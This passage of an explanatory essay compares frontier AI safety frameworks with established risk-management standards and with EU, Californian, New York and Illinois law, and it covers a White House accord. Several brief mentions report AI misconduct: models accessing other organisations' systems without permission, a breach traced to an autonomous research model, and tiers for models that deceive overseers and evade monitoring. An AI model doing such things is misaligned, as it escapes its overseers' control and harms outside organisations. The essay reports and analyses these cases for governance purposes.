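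The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. But they don't settle whether the commitment for a company in the lead now applies. That commitment covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give a date. Anthropic would also struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor was close, because OpenAI and Google are building frontier models too.

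Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by July.

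Anthropic withheld some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models, because it could help other developers move faster. This is a general problem with judging models against their rivals. The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to check. But these developers are competitors, and the most useful details are often the ones they most want to keep secret.

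Anthropic's recent conduct has been more cautious than its commitments require. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company announced the delay without waiting for its competitors, and that its chief executive said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic evidently thinks some restraint is worthwhile even when others do not join in. But a delay of several weeks sets a company back much less than an open-ended pause, so it does not contradict the reasoning behind the rewrite.

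GovAI argued that if the problem was collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The company has since moved in that direction. Johnson reports that it urged federal pauses on AI training, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

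Anthropic has not changed its policy since announcing that it had met the threshold, so its commitments on competitors are the same. Its policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as the current one.

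## Do frontier frameworks meet the standards of established risk management?

In established risk management, a company first decides how much risk it will accept and then works out what to measure. Critics argue that AI companies have skipped this first step and several others, which would make their frameworks less rigorous than the discipline they extend. Anthropic's policy, for example, does not link its threshold for automated AI research to a probability of catastrophe.

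The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative tested this criticism step by step in October 2025. It compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their frameworks.

### Finding the risks

Under ISO 31000, a company has to search for its risks by examining data, working practices and the people it could affect, and to record the limits of what it knows. A frontier framework usually starts from a list of risks chosen in advance. OpenAI and Microsoft call their assessments "holistic", but the comparison found no clear account of what that involves. Companies also cite red-teaming, in which testers attack a model, as a way both to discover new risks and to test safeguards. These are different tasks,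 because a tester told to break a weapons filter may never notice an unrelated danger.

The standards are broader, but they give less practical help than they seem to. Companion standards contain the detailed techniques, such as the hazard and operability study, in which engineers go through a system and ask what would happen if there were more, less or none of each quantity. This works well for quantities such as the flow through a pipe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that such methods can be hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because engineers developed them for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour.

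The frameworks' one advantage at this step is that OpenAI and Meta publish the tests a risk must pass to get onto the list. The Oxford paper recommends that future standards for frontier AI include such criteria.

### How much risk is acceptable

The gap is widest at the next step, setting risk criteria. Under ISO/IEC 23894, a company should consider how it will define and measure consequences and likelihood, how it will keep those measurements consistent, and how it will treat several risks in combination. Some industries turn their criteria into a single number. American aviation allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For one aircraft in the air all day, every day, that is

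1,000,000,000 ÷ (24 × 365) ≈ 114,155 years.

A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would reach a billion hours in about 33 years, much sooner than a single aircraft would. Anyone can do this calculation and decide whether the limit is strict enough.

Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, safety engineers commonly apply the rule that an operator must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

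AI companies mostly describe their thresholds in words and leave out likelihood. OpenAI defines how large a harm must be to count as severe, but not what probability of it is acceptable. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills thousands, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Both could count as giving novices "meaningful" help and so be rated High, although the first is a thousand times more likely to enable such an attack.

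Readers also can't tell whether "High" means the same amount of risk in biology as in cybersecurity. If it doesn't, a company may be spending most of its effort on the smaller danger. Anthropic was among the companies that were more open about where their thresholds came from. It modelled its original AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. That explains why it used levels, but not why it set each threshold where it did.

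The standards are clearly stronger here, because capability is only part of the risk. The same model becomes more dangerous if more criminals start using it, even though its test scores stay the same. Capability thresholds are still useful in practice because testers can check for a capability before anyone is harmed.

### From test results to a level of risk

The standards call for analysing risk with several methods, checking whether existing safeguards work, and then estimating severity and likelihood. AI companies rely heavily on capability evaluations, and they seldom explain how they turn a score into an estimate of risk or how they combine conflicting results. For example, a model might do very well on a virology exam but give novices no measurable help in a laboratory. Most frameworks leave it to a senior group to judge what the two results mean together.

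Medical device makers also follow a stricter rule under ISO 14971, which lets them reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences could create new hazards. AI companies take similar shortcuts. Meta uses comparable models to choose which tests to run, and Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 5 partly because it was weaker than Mythos 5. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative could not establish whether these companies check the differences between models as carefully.

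The frameworks do better at specifying when a model needs closer assessment. Microsoft first tests for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs a deeper assessment only if it finds them. Anthropic had a similar two-stage process. Guide 51 gives detailed advice on risk analysis but has no such trigger for a deeper assessment. The Oxford researchers had also not seen earlier AI standards include testing a model with tools and other aids.

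### From a level of risk to a decision

Frameworks are also more definite than ISO 31000 about how a company should respond to a risk. Each of Meta's 2025 ratings led to a set response, while a company that follows ISO 31000 may treat the risk, study it further or do nothing.

The standards are more thorough than the frameworks about how a company makes its decision. Under Guide 51, staff evaluate a risk before they add safeguards and again afterwards, which separates the choice of safeguards from the choice to release. Microsoft does this, but the comparison found it less common at other companies. The standards also require a company to record its evaluation and have the right level of management confirm it. AI companies often send results to senior staff, but rarely publish what those staff considered or how they compared it with the threshold.

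Companies also tend to judge each risk separately. Suppose a developer accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe each year from cyberattacks, another 1% from biological weapons and another 1% from loss of control. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% a year.

Established risk management has methods for judging whether the total risk is acceptable. According to *Open Problems*, AI companies' frameworks often omit this step or leave it implicit, so nobody has to decide whether a given total, such as 3%, is too high.

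### Choosing safeguards

Guide 51 ranks safeguards in this order: safe design, guards and protective devices, and information for users. Design comes first because a guard can fail and a user can ignore a warning, whereas a danger that the designer has removed usually stays removed.

AI companies sort their safeguards by purpose, such as preventing misuse or theft, and most of these safeguards are what Guide 51 calls guards. The closest equivalent to safe design is keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data. *Open Problems* cites early evidence that this can robustly keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects, though it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable, because attackers can often restore it. Following the order in Guide 51 would therefore be useful for managing biological weapons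 risk, because a developer would ask whether the model needs the knowledge at all before asking how to filter its answers.

The frameworks go further than the AI standards on safeguards, since they include misuse filters, layered defences and staged release, which rarely appear in the standards. But companies seldom explain how they will implement these measures or why they chose them. OpenAI is an exception, since it explains how it selects safeguards and decides whether they are sufficient.

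### Outside testers and incident reports

Two features of the frameworks, outside testing and incident reporting, have little equivalent in the general standards. Several companies bring in outside testers, and OpenAI provides for outsiders to attack its safeguards as well as its models. The standards encourage consultation, which can mean no more than asking for opinions. Companies including Microsoft and Anthropic have set up ways to report serious incidents, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers essential for frontier AI. ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address such reporting.

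Both features depend on what the company does next, as the alert before the Hugging Face breach showed. The standards put more weight on the resources behind a process, requiring a company to give risk management enough people and money. Most frameworks are vague about this or leave it out.

### Twelve frameworks, graded

Unlike the Oxford paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. Companies could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on each criterion. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

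Anthropic came first with

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34%.

The table gives a selection of the results. The last row combines the highest mark that any company earned on each criterion.

| Company | Finding risks | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
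| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best mark on each criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Some of the lowest marks were for finding unknown risks. Nine companies scored 0% and none scored above 10%. OpenAI had done better in its 2023 trial framework, which included a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk.

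Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta did best, at 22%, because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent. No company defined its tolerance by combining a severity with a probability. Measures against loss of control were also weak, with a median score of 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research partly as a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress, but its revised framework referred only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. The revised framework also replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function".

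xAI's draft of February 2025 included a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards, which the final version in August dropped. The final version also changed "would" to "may" throughout and removed specific capability thresholds. In July, between the two versions, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, but it should explain them when one of its own models has just passed the old one.

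### How much weight the grades can bear

The grades apply to documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. The graders also checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was adequate, so a company could earn a high mark for a precise threshold that it had set far too high.

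All six authors worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, and they took their criteria from a framework SaferAI had proposed. Three of them had helped write that proposal. A low mark therefore partly reflects that a company has not adopted SaferAI's approach. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The Oxford comparison is not fully independent either, because three of its authors worked at SaferAI too.

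The ranking also depends on the weights. Without governance, OpenAI would average 33% and Anthropic 29%, while G42 would drop to 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at 23% each. The finding that all the scores are low is much more reliable than the ranking.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) reached similar conclusions, finding that companies still lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic again came first overall, OpenAI led on risk assessment, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. No company scored above a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

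That index also covers areas such as technical research and current harms, so it can't show how much the frameworks themselves have improved. Stelling and colleagues graded the Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The new policy would probably lose marks for dropping the promise to pause and gain some for its regular Risk Reports.

### A tolerance that staff can measure

SaferAI's remedy is the proposal by Campos and colleagues. A company first states its risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity. It then chooses a key risk indicator as a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator as a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of attackers they stop. A step-by-step model of the attack connects these two indicators to the tolerance, so any two of the three determine the third. If the company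 cannot make its safeguards as strong as required, it must pause development.

Here is an invented example. A developer will accept no more than a 1% chance each year that its model causes a cyberattack costing at least $500 million. It expects 40 criminal groups a year to try to use the model for such an attack. For each score on a hacking test, experts estimate how much the model would add to one group's chance of success. The expected number of extra attacks a year is

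40 × share of groups that get past the safeguards × added chance of success.

When this number is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one attack, so the developer has to keep it at or below 0.01.

| Score on the hacking test | Added chance of success for each group | Extra attacks a year without safeguards | Share of groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1% | 0.04 | 75% |
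| 60% | 0.5% | 0.2 | 95% |
| 80% | 2% | 0.8 | 98.75% |

If the developer's safeguards stop 96% of attackers, it can release a model that scores 60% but not one that scores 80%. Outsiders can challenge any of the figures. For instance, a critic who expects 80 groups can double the risk estimate and work out what safeguards the developer would then need.

The developer can also do most of this work before training begins. If it expects its next model to score 80%, it knows its present safeguards will not be enough and can start improving them before a finished model is waiting for release.

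Campos and colleagues compare risk tolerance to a budget. If a company uses more of it on coding ability, which raises the risk of cyberattacks, it has less left for other dangers. The company would therefore have to consider its total risk as well as each risk separately. They believe regulators should set the tolerance, as in aviation, and that companies should publish their own until then.

### Numbers without data

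The weak point of the example is the second column, because nobody has good data on how much a model adds to a criminal's chance of success. Suppose the true figure for a model that scores 60% is 5%, not 0.5%. Safeguards that stop 95% of groups would then leave

40 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.1 extra attacks a year,

ten times what the developer meant to accept. *Open Problems* warns that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps risk within a tolerance.

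This is a strong reason not to treat the result as a measurement, but a weaker reason not to write the estimate down. A company that judges a model's help to be "meaningful" has also made an estimate, which nobody else can examine. The developer could publish a range and plan for the worse end. If experts put the added chance between 0.1% and 2%, the developer would plan for 2% and need safeguards that stop 98.75% of groups. Campos and colleagues also allow a company to describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability, which suits harms that are hard to value in money.

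Defenders of the companies' approach can also point to how slowly standards change. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the IEC's review periods range from three to twelve years, while AI companies revise their frameworks much more often. A standard that named particular tests could be out of date before it was published. But the requirements that the frameworks most often fail to meet are of a kind that doesn't go out of date, such as explaining why a threshold is set where it is.

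Another reply is that the standards were written before general-purpose AI, or for narrower systems, and so assume that a company knows what its product is for. This objection holds for publicly released models but is much weaker for internal use, where staff know who is using a model, for what task and with what access. The Oxford paper suggests that the usual work on scope and context may apply to internal use. Such use can itself cause severe harm, and the Hugging Face breach began with it.

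Stelling and colleagues add that vague wording may suit a company that is still learning how to manage these risks. A firm rule based on poor science can lead to bad decisions, as Anthropic found with some of its early testing requirements. But vague wording also makes a framework much less useful to outsiders checking whether a company has kept its promises.

### Hard problems and neglected ones

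*Open Problems* lists 39 unsolved problems in managing frontier AI risk and classifies them by cause.

| Cause | Share of the problems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies do not properly apply methods that already exist | About a third | Listing foreseeable misuse; overseeing AI use inside the company; making outside assessors independent |
| Frontier AI does not fit the usual methods | Almost half | Tying acceptable risk to actual harm; adding up very different risks; foreseeing events with no precedent |
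| Experts have not agreed on an answer | About a fifth | Keeping capability tests valid as models improve; knowing how well new safeguards work; removing knowledge permanently |

The first group is largely due to neglect, while the other two need new methods or new evidence. Some of the low grades are therefore excusable, since nobody has a proven way to convert a test score into a probability of catastrophe. In SaferAI's ratings for analysis and evaluation, a company that matched the best mark any company received on each criterion would still score only 39%, which suggests that good methods are missing across the industry.

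Some gaps combine a hard problem with an easy one. Proving that a model stays within a risk tolerance is hard, but a company's leaders could choose a tolerance now. Similarly, nobody can promise to find all unknown dangers, but a company can pay a team to look for them and report what it finds.

Low scores are hardest to excuse in governance, because boards, risk officers and auditors have done this work in other industries for decades. A company that matched the best mark on each governance criterion would score 75%, but the median score is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside testers report, although making that promise requires no new science.

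## Does the law now require the extra layer?

The European Union and California already require the largest AI developers to manage catastrophic risks separately from everyday ones, a practice that used to be voluntary. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. Under these laws, each company still makes most of the decisions about how strict its framework should be.

The weakness of the voluntary version was that nobody could enforce it. According to the UK government's announcement, companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also made the simpler promise to publish a framework, but several signatories missed the deadline without any penalty.

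### Two layers in European law

The EU AI Act sets basic duties for every general-purpose model and further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market or society. With some exceptions for open-source models, all providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

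The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter (learned number) and each token of text. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore need

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations.

That is three times the European threshold, but less than a third of California's threshold of 10^26. Computing power is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, but it is only a rough guide to danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on a compute threshold.

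The two European layers resemble the companies' own design, except that the lower layer deals mostly with documentation and copyright, not with scoring and treating risks. The closest European equivalent to ordinary risk management is in another part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the detail on assessing systemic risk that the Act leaves out. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did in 2025, must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

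Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter agree to write a framework and keep it up to date. The framework must define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that none of the company's models has reached. The company must explain why it considers a given level of risk acceptable, which safeguards it will use at each tier, and when it expects its models to pass the highest tier they have reached.

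Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. Before releasing a model, it combines its test results with other evidence, allows a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory must add safeguards or hold the model back. It sends its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office in a model report.

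Under its Frontier Governance Framework, for example, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. A serious incident or further training that changes what the model can do can trigger an earlier update. OpenAI also assesses the framework itself at least once a year.

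The Code addresses several criticisms risk managers have made of voluntary frameworks. It requires companies to state when they would accept a risk, and it prevents them from dropping manipulation on the grounds that it is hard to measure. But each company still defines its own risk tiers. Europe has no equivalent of the American aviation limit on catastrophic failures, so two companies could accept different levels of risk and both argue that they comply. The AI Office can challenge them, and the Act gives the Commission power to restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

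### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. Smaller developers of frontier models don't need a framework, but they must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

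New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. The table compares the two laws with the European rules.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the framework is only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
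| What they must publish | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed; the AI Office gets the full versions | The framework, and a transparency report with each new model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

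The penalties are very different for a large company. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to

3% × $20 billion = $600 million.

California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, which that developer earns in about 26 minutes. One failure could involve several violations, and a public court case might hurt the company more than the fine. Even so, the fine alone gives a large company little reason to delay a valuable model.

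The reporting deadlines are hard to compare directly because the European Code and California law define incidents differently. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt. Under the European Code, the developer has five days to report this as a serious security breach. In California, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the developer might never have to report it. California does require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Deciding whether an accident like the Hugging Face breach meets that description would take some legal argument.

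Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit is a stronger check than publication because an auditor can look at records that the public never sees. The 2028 start gives auditors time to learn the work, but it is a long wait given how fast AI develops.

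### A framework to follow, or a standard to meet

All three state laws require a large developer to have a framework. California's law, SB 53, also makes it an offence for a developer to violate its own framework or make false or misleading statements about it. Before SB 53, a company that broke a promise in its framework risked little more than bad publicity.

California's law lists the subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models that the company uses only internally, but it does not set the thresholds. One developer could tighten its safeguards when a model can help a novice make a known weapon, while another could wait until a model can design a new weapon without human help. Both could comply, even though the second would allow much more danger and have an easier framework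 to follow.

Europe comes closer to setting a standard for a framework's content, because the Act itself requires providers to reduce systemic risk. A company that followed a weak framework could still be breaking European law. In California, the framework's weakness would be public but not necessarily illegal.

Publication makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. SaferAI's graders found that Google DeepMind and xAI both weakened commitments in 2025 without a clear explanation. California now requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The reasons might be poor, but critics could respond to them.

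The state law also covers models that have not been released. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how they have assessed catastrophic risk from internal use. This partly fills a gap in the companies' own frameworks, which have focused on release.

### Why companies keep separate documents

A company that put everything into one document would have to reconcile its own definitions with those of several governments. When OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it said the document applied the relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. The new framework overlaps with the existing one but differs in scope.

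| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law | Legal duties in California and the EU |
| Harm covered | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
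| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation |
| If safeguards fall short | No release at High; development halts at Critical | No deployment until further safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |

Some of the tiers match the High and Critical thresholds. Tier 3 for cyberattacks has the same two conditions as Critical, and Tier 2 for biology matches High. The same tests can therefore be used for both documents.

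The legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, goes further on loss of control than the Preparedness Framework, which has no High or Critical threshold for a model that deceives its overseers and leaves the problem to further research. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can do complex work about as well as a human expert and reliably avoid detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning. It reaches Tier 3 if it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement, but even exploratory tiers give testers something to look for.

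The law has brought the risk of manipulation back into a framework, but it hasn't produced a good way to measure that risk. OpenAI lists election interference and influence operations among the risks, yet has no tiers for them and describes its approach as exploratory.

Anthropic also separates its policy from its legal duties. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which handles the statutory definitions, so Anthropic can use "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company can then revise that policy without rewriting a legal document each time, but readers have to consult both documents to learn what it has promised about a particular danger.

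### Does this strengthen the layer or divide it?

Legal documents strengthen the extra layer by covering smaller disasters and more kinds of risk than the companies' own frameworks do. A government can also penalise a company for ignoring them. They formalise some decisions too. For example, OpenAI records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. Material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework go to a committee of the board and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish company, which is responsible for compliance with the European Code.

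This division may make OpenAI's strictest promise, to halt development at Critical, one of the hardest to enforce. The promise is in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, so the duty to follow a published framework applies most directly to the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI broke the promise, California could perhaps argue that the company had misled the public, but this would be harder than pointing to a breach of the designated framework.

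Once a broken promise can lead to a fine, a company's lawyers will prefer modest promises that the company is sure to keep. A separate voluntary document gives safety staff room to set more ambitious goals, but it would be much less useful if managers came to treat the legal minimum as the real requirement and the voluntary document as publicity.

Under the European arrangement, OpenAI keeps a Safety and Security Framework for the Code, and its public document is only a summary of that framework. Withholding details is reasonable where they would help an attacker, but it means that outsiders, unlike the AI Office, cannot judge the full version.

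### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. A presidential order in June 2026 created a 30-day window in which security agencies can review the most cyber-capable models, but it gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August the government met leading AI companies and produced another voluntary framework but did not publish it. Smaller developers objected to the secrecy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

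On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four parts:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
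- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Some reports call the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball uses that name for a four-point plan that the same six companies signed after the same White House meeting, so the two names almost certainly refer to one agreement.

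The Accord gave no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
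| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

This closely resembles the separation of duties that banks use, including the internal audit that most AI companies' frameworks left out. The Accord also applies during training and asks companies to ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways, a direct response to recent accidents. Besides OpenAI's, Mascellino mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and a testing incident at Meta.

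The agreement has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the audit itself has no deadline. The companies also set the minimum standards for their own controls, so an auditor could confirm that a control works as designed even if the design allows far too much risk.

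The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and two representatives, one from each party, released a draft Great American AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision for lawmakers. By the time of the Accord, Congress was still at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

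### Who should check the companies?

People who accept that frontier AI needs extra scrutiny still disagree about how much of it to leave to the developers. The administration and some free-market groups favour self-regulation. Trump argued that models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to inspect. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called a path towards a self-regulation standard in many ways a positive step, but noted that other questions remain unanswered.

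The speed of AI progress is a better argument for self-regulation than the technology's complexity. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. A law that named particular tests could become outdated in the same way. That is a reason to avoid detailed rules, but it has little force against a law like California's, which lets a company update its methods as long as it publishes and follows them. Complexity is a reason to give inspectors expertise and access, and outside groups such as METR have already examined companies' internal models.

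*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach as a middle way. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The writers also value the law because it would produce evidence for later policy and help lawmakers judge when to act.

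So far, California relies more on trusting AI developers than on verifying what they say. The Carnegie report calls for a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Some of its contributors now work for organisations with a stake in the law, including one writer at Anthropic, an adviser at OpenAI, and another writer at the California office that receives the incident reports. Their jobs give them useful knowledge, but are also a reason to treat their confidence in the approach with some caution.

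Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord, proposes in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) that governments run compulsory tests on models at "the true frontier" before release, alongside tests by independent assessors and the companies themselves. Governments may have secret information about weapons that a company cannot use in its own tests, and they do not earn money from a release. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the proposal because it sells AI too, and the tests might apply mainly to rivals with more advanced models, depending on where governments set the threshold.

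Testing before release would come too late to prevent an accident during development. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never released, so a release test would not have covered it. To address part of this problem, Microsoft proposes limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as risk increases, and a "safety brake" outside the model that can stop unauthorised activity. It also wants legislators to give governments powers in advance, up to restricting access to computing power, for abilities too dangerous to leave to a private company's decision.

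Audits and government tests would not make a developer pay for the damage it causes. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued after the Accord that reducing AI's risks requires strong legal liability and regulation, and a change to the competition that pushes companies into unsafe decisions. The courts have begun to consider liability. According to Duball, a class action over the Hugging Face breach accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-access law and argues that the company cannot use its models' autonomous actions as an excuse.
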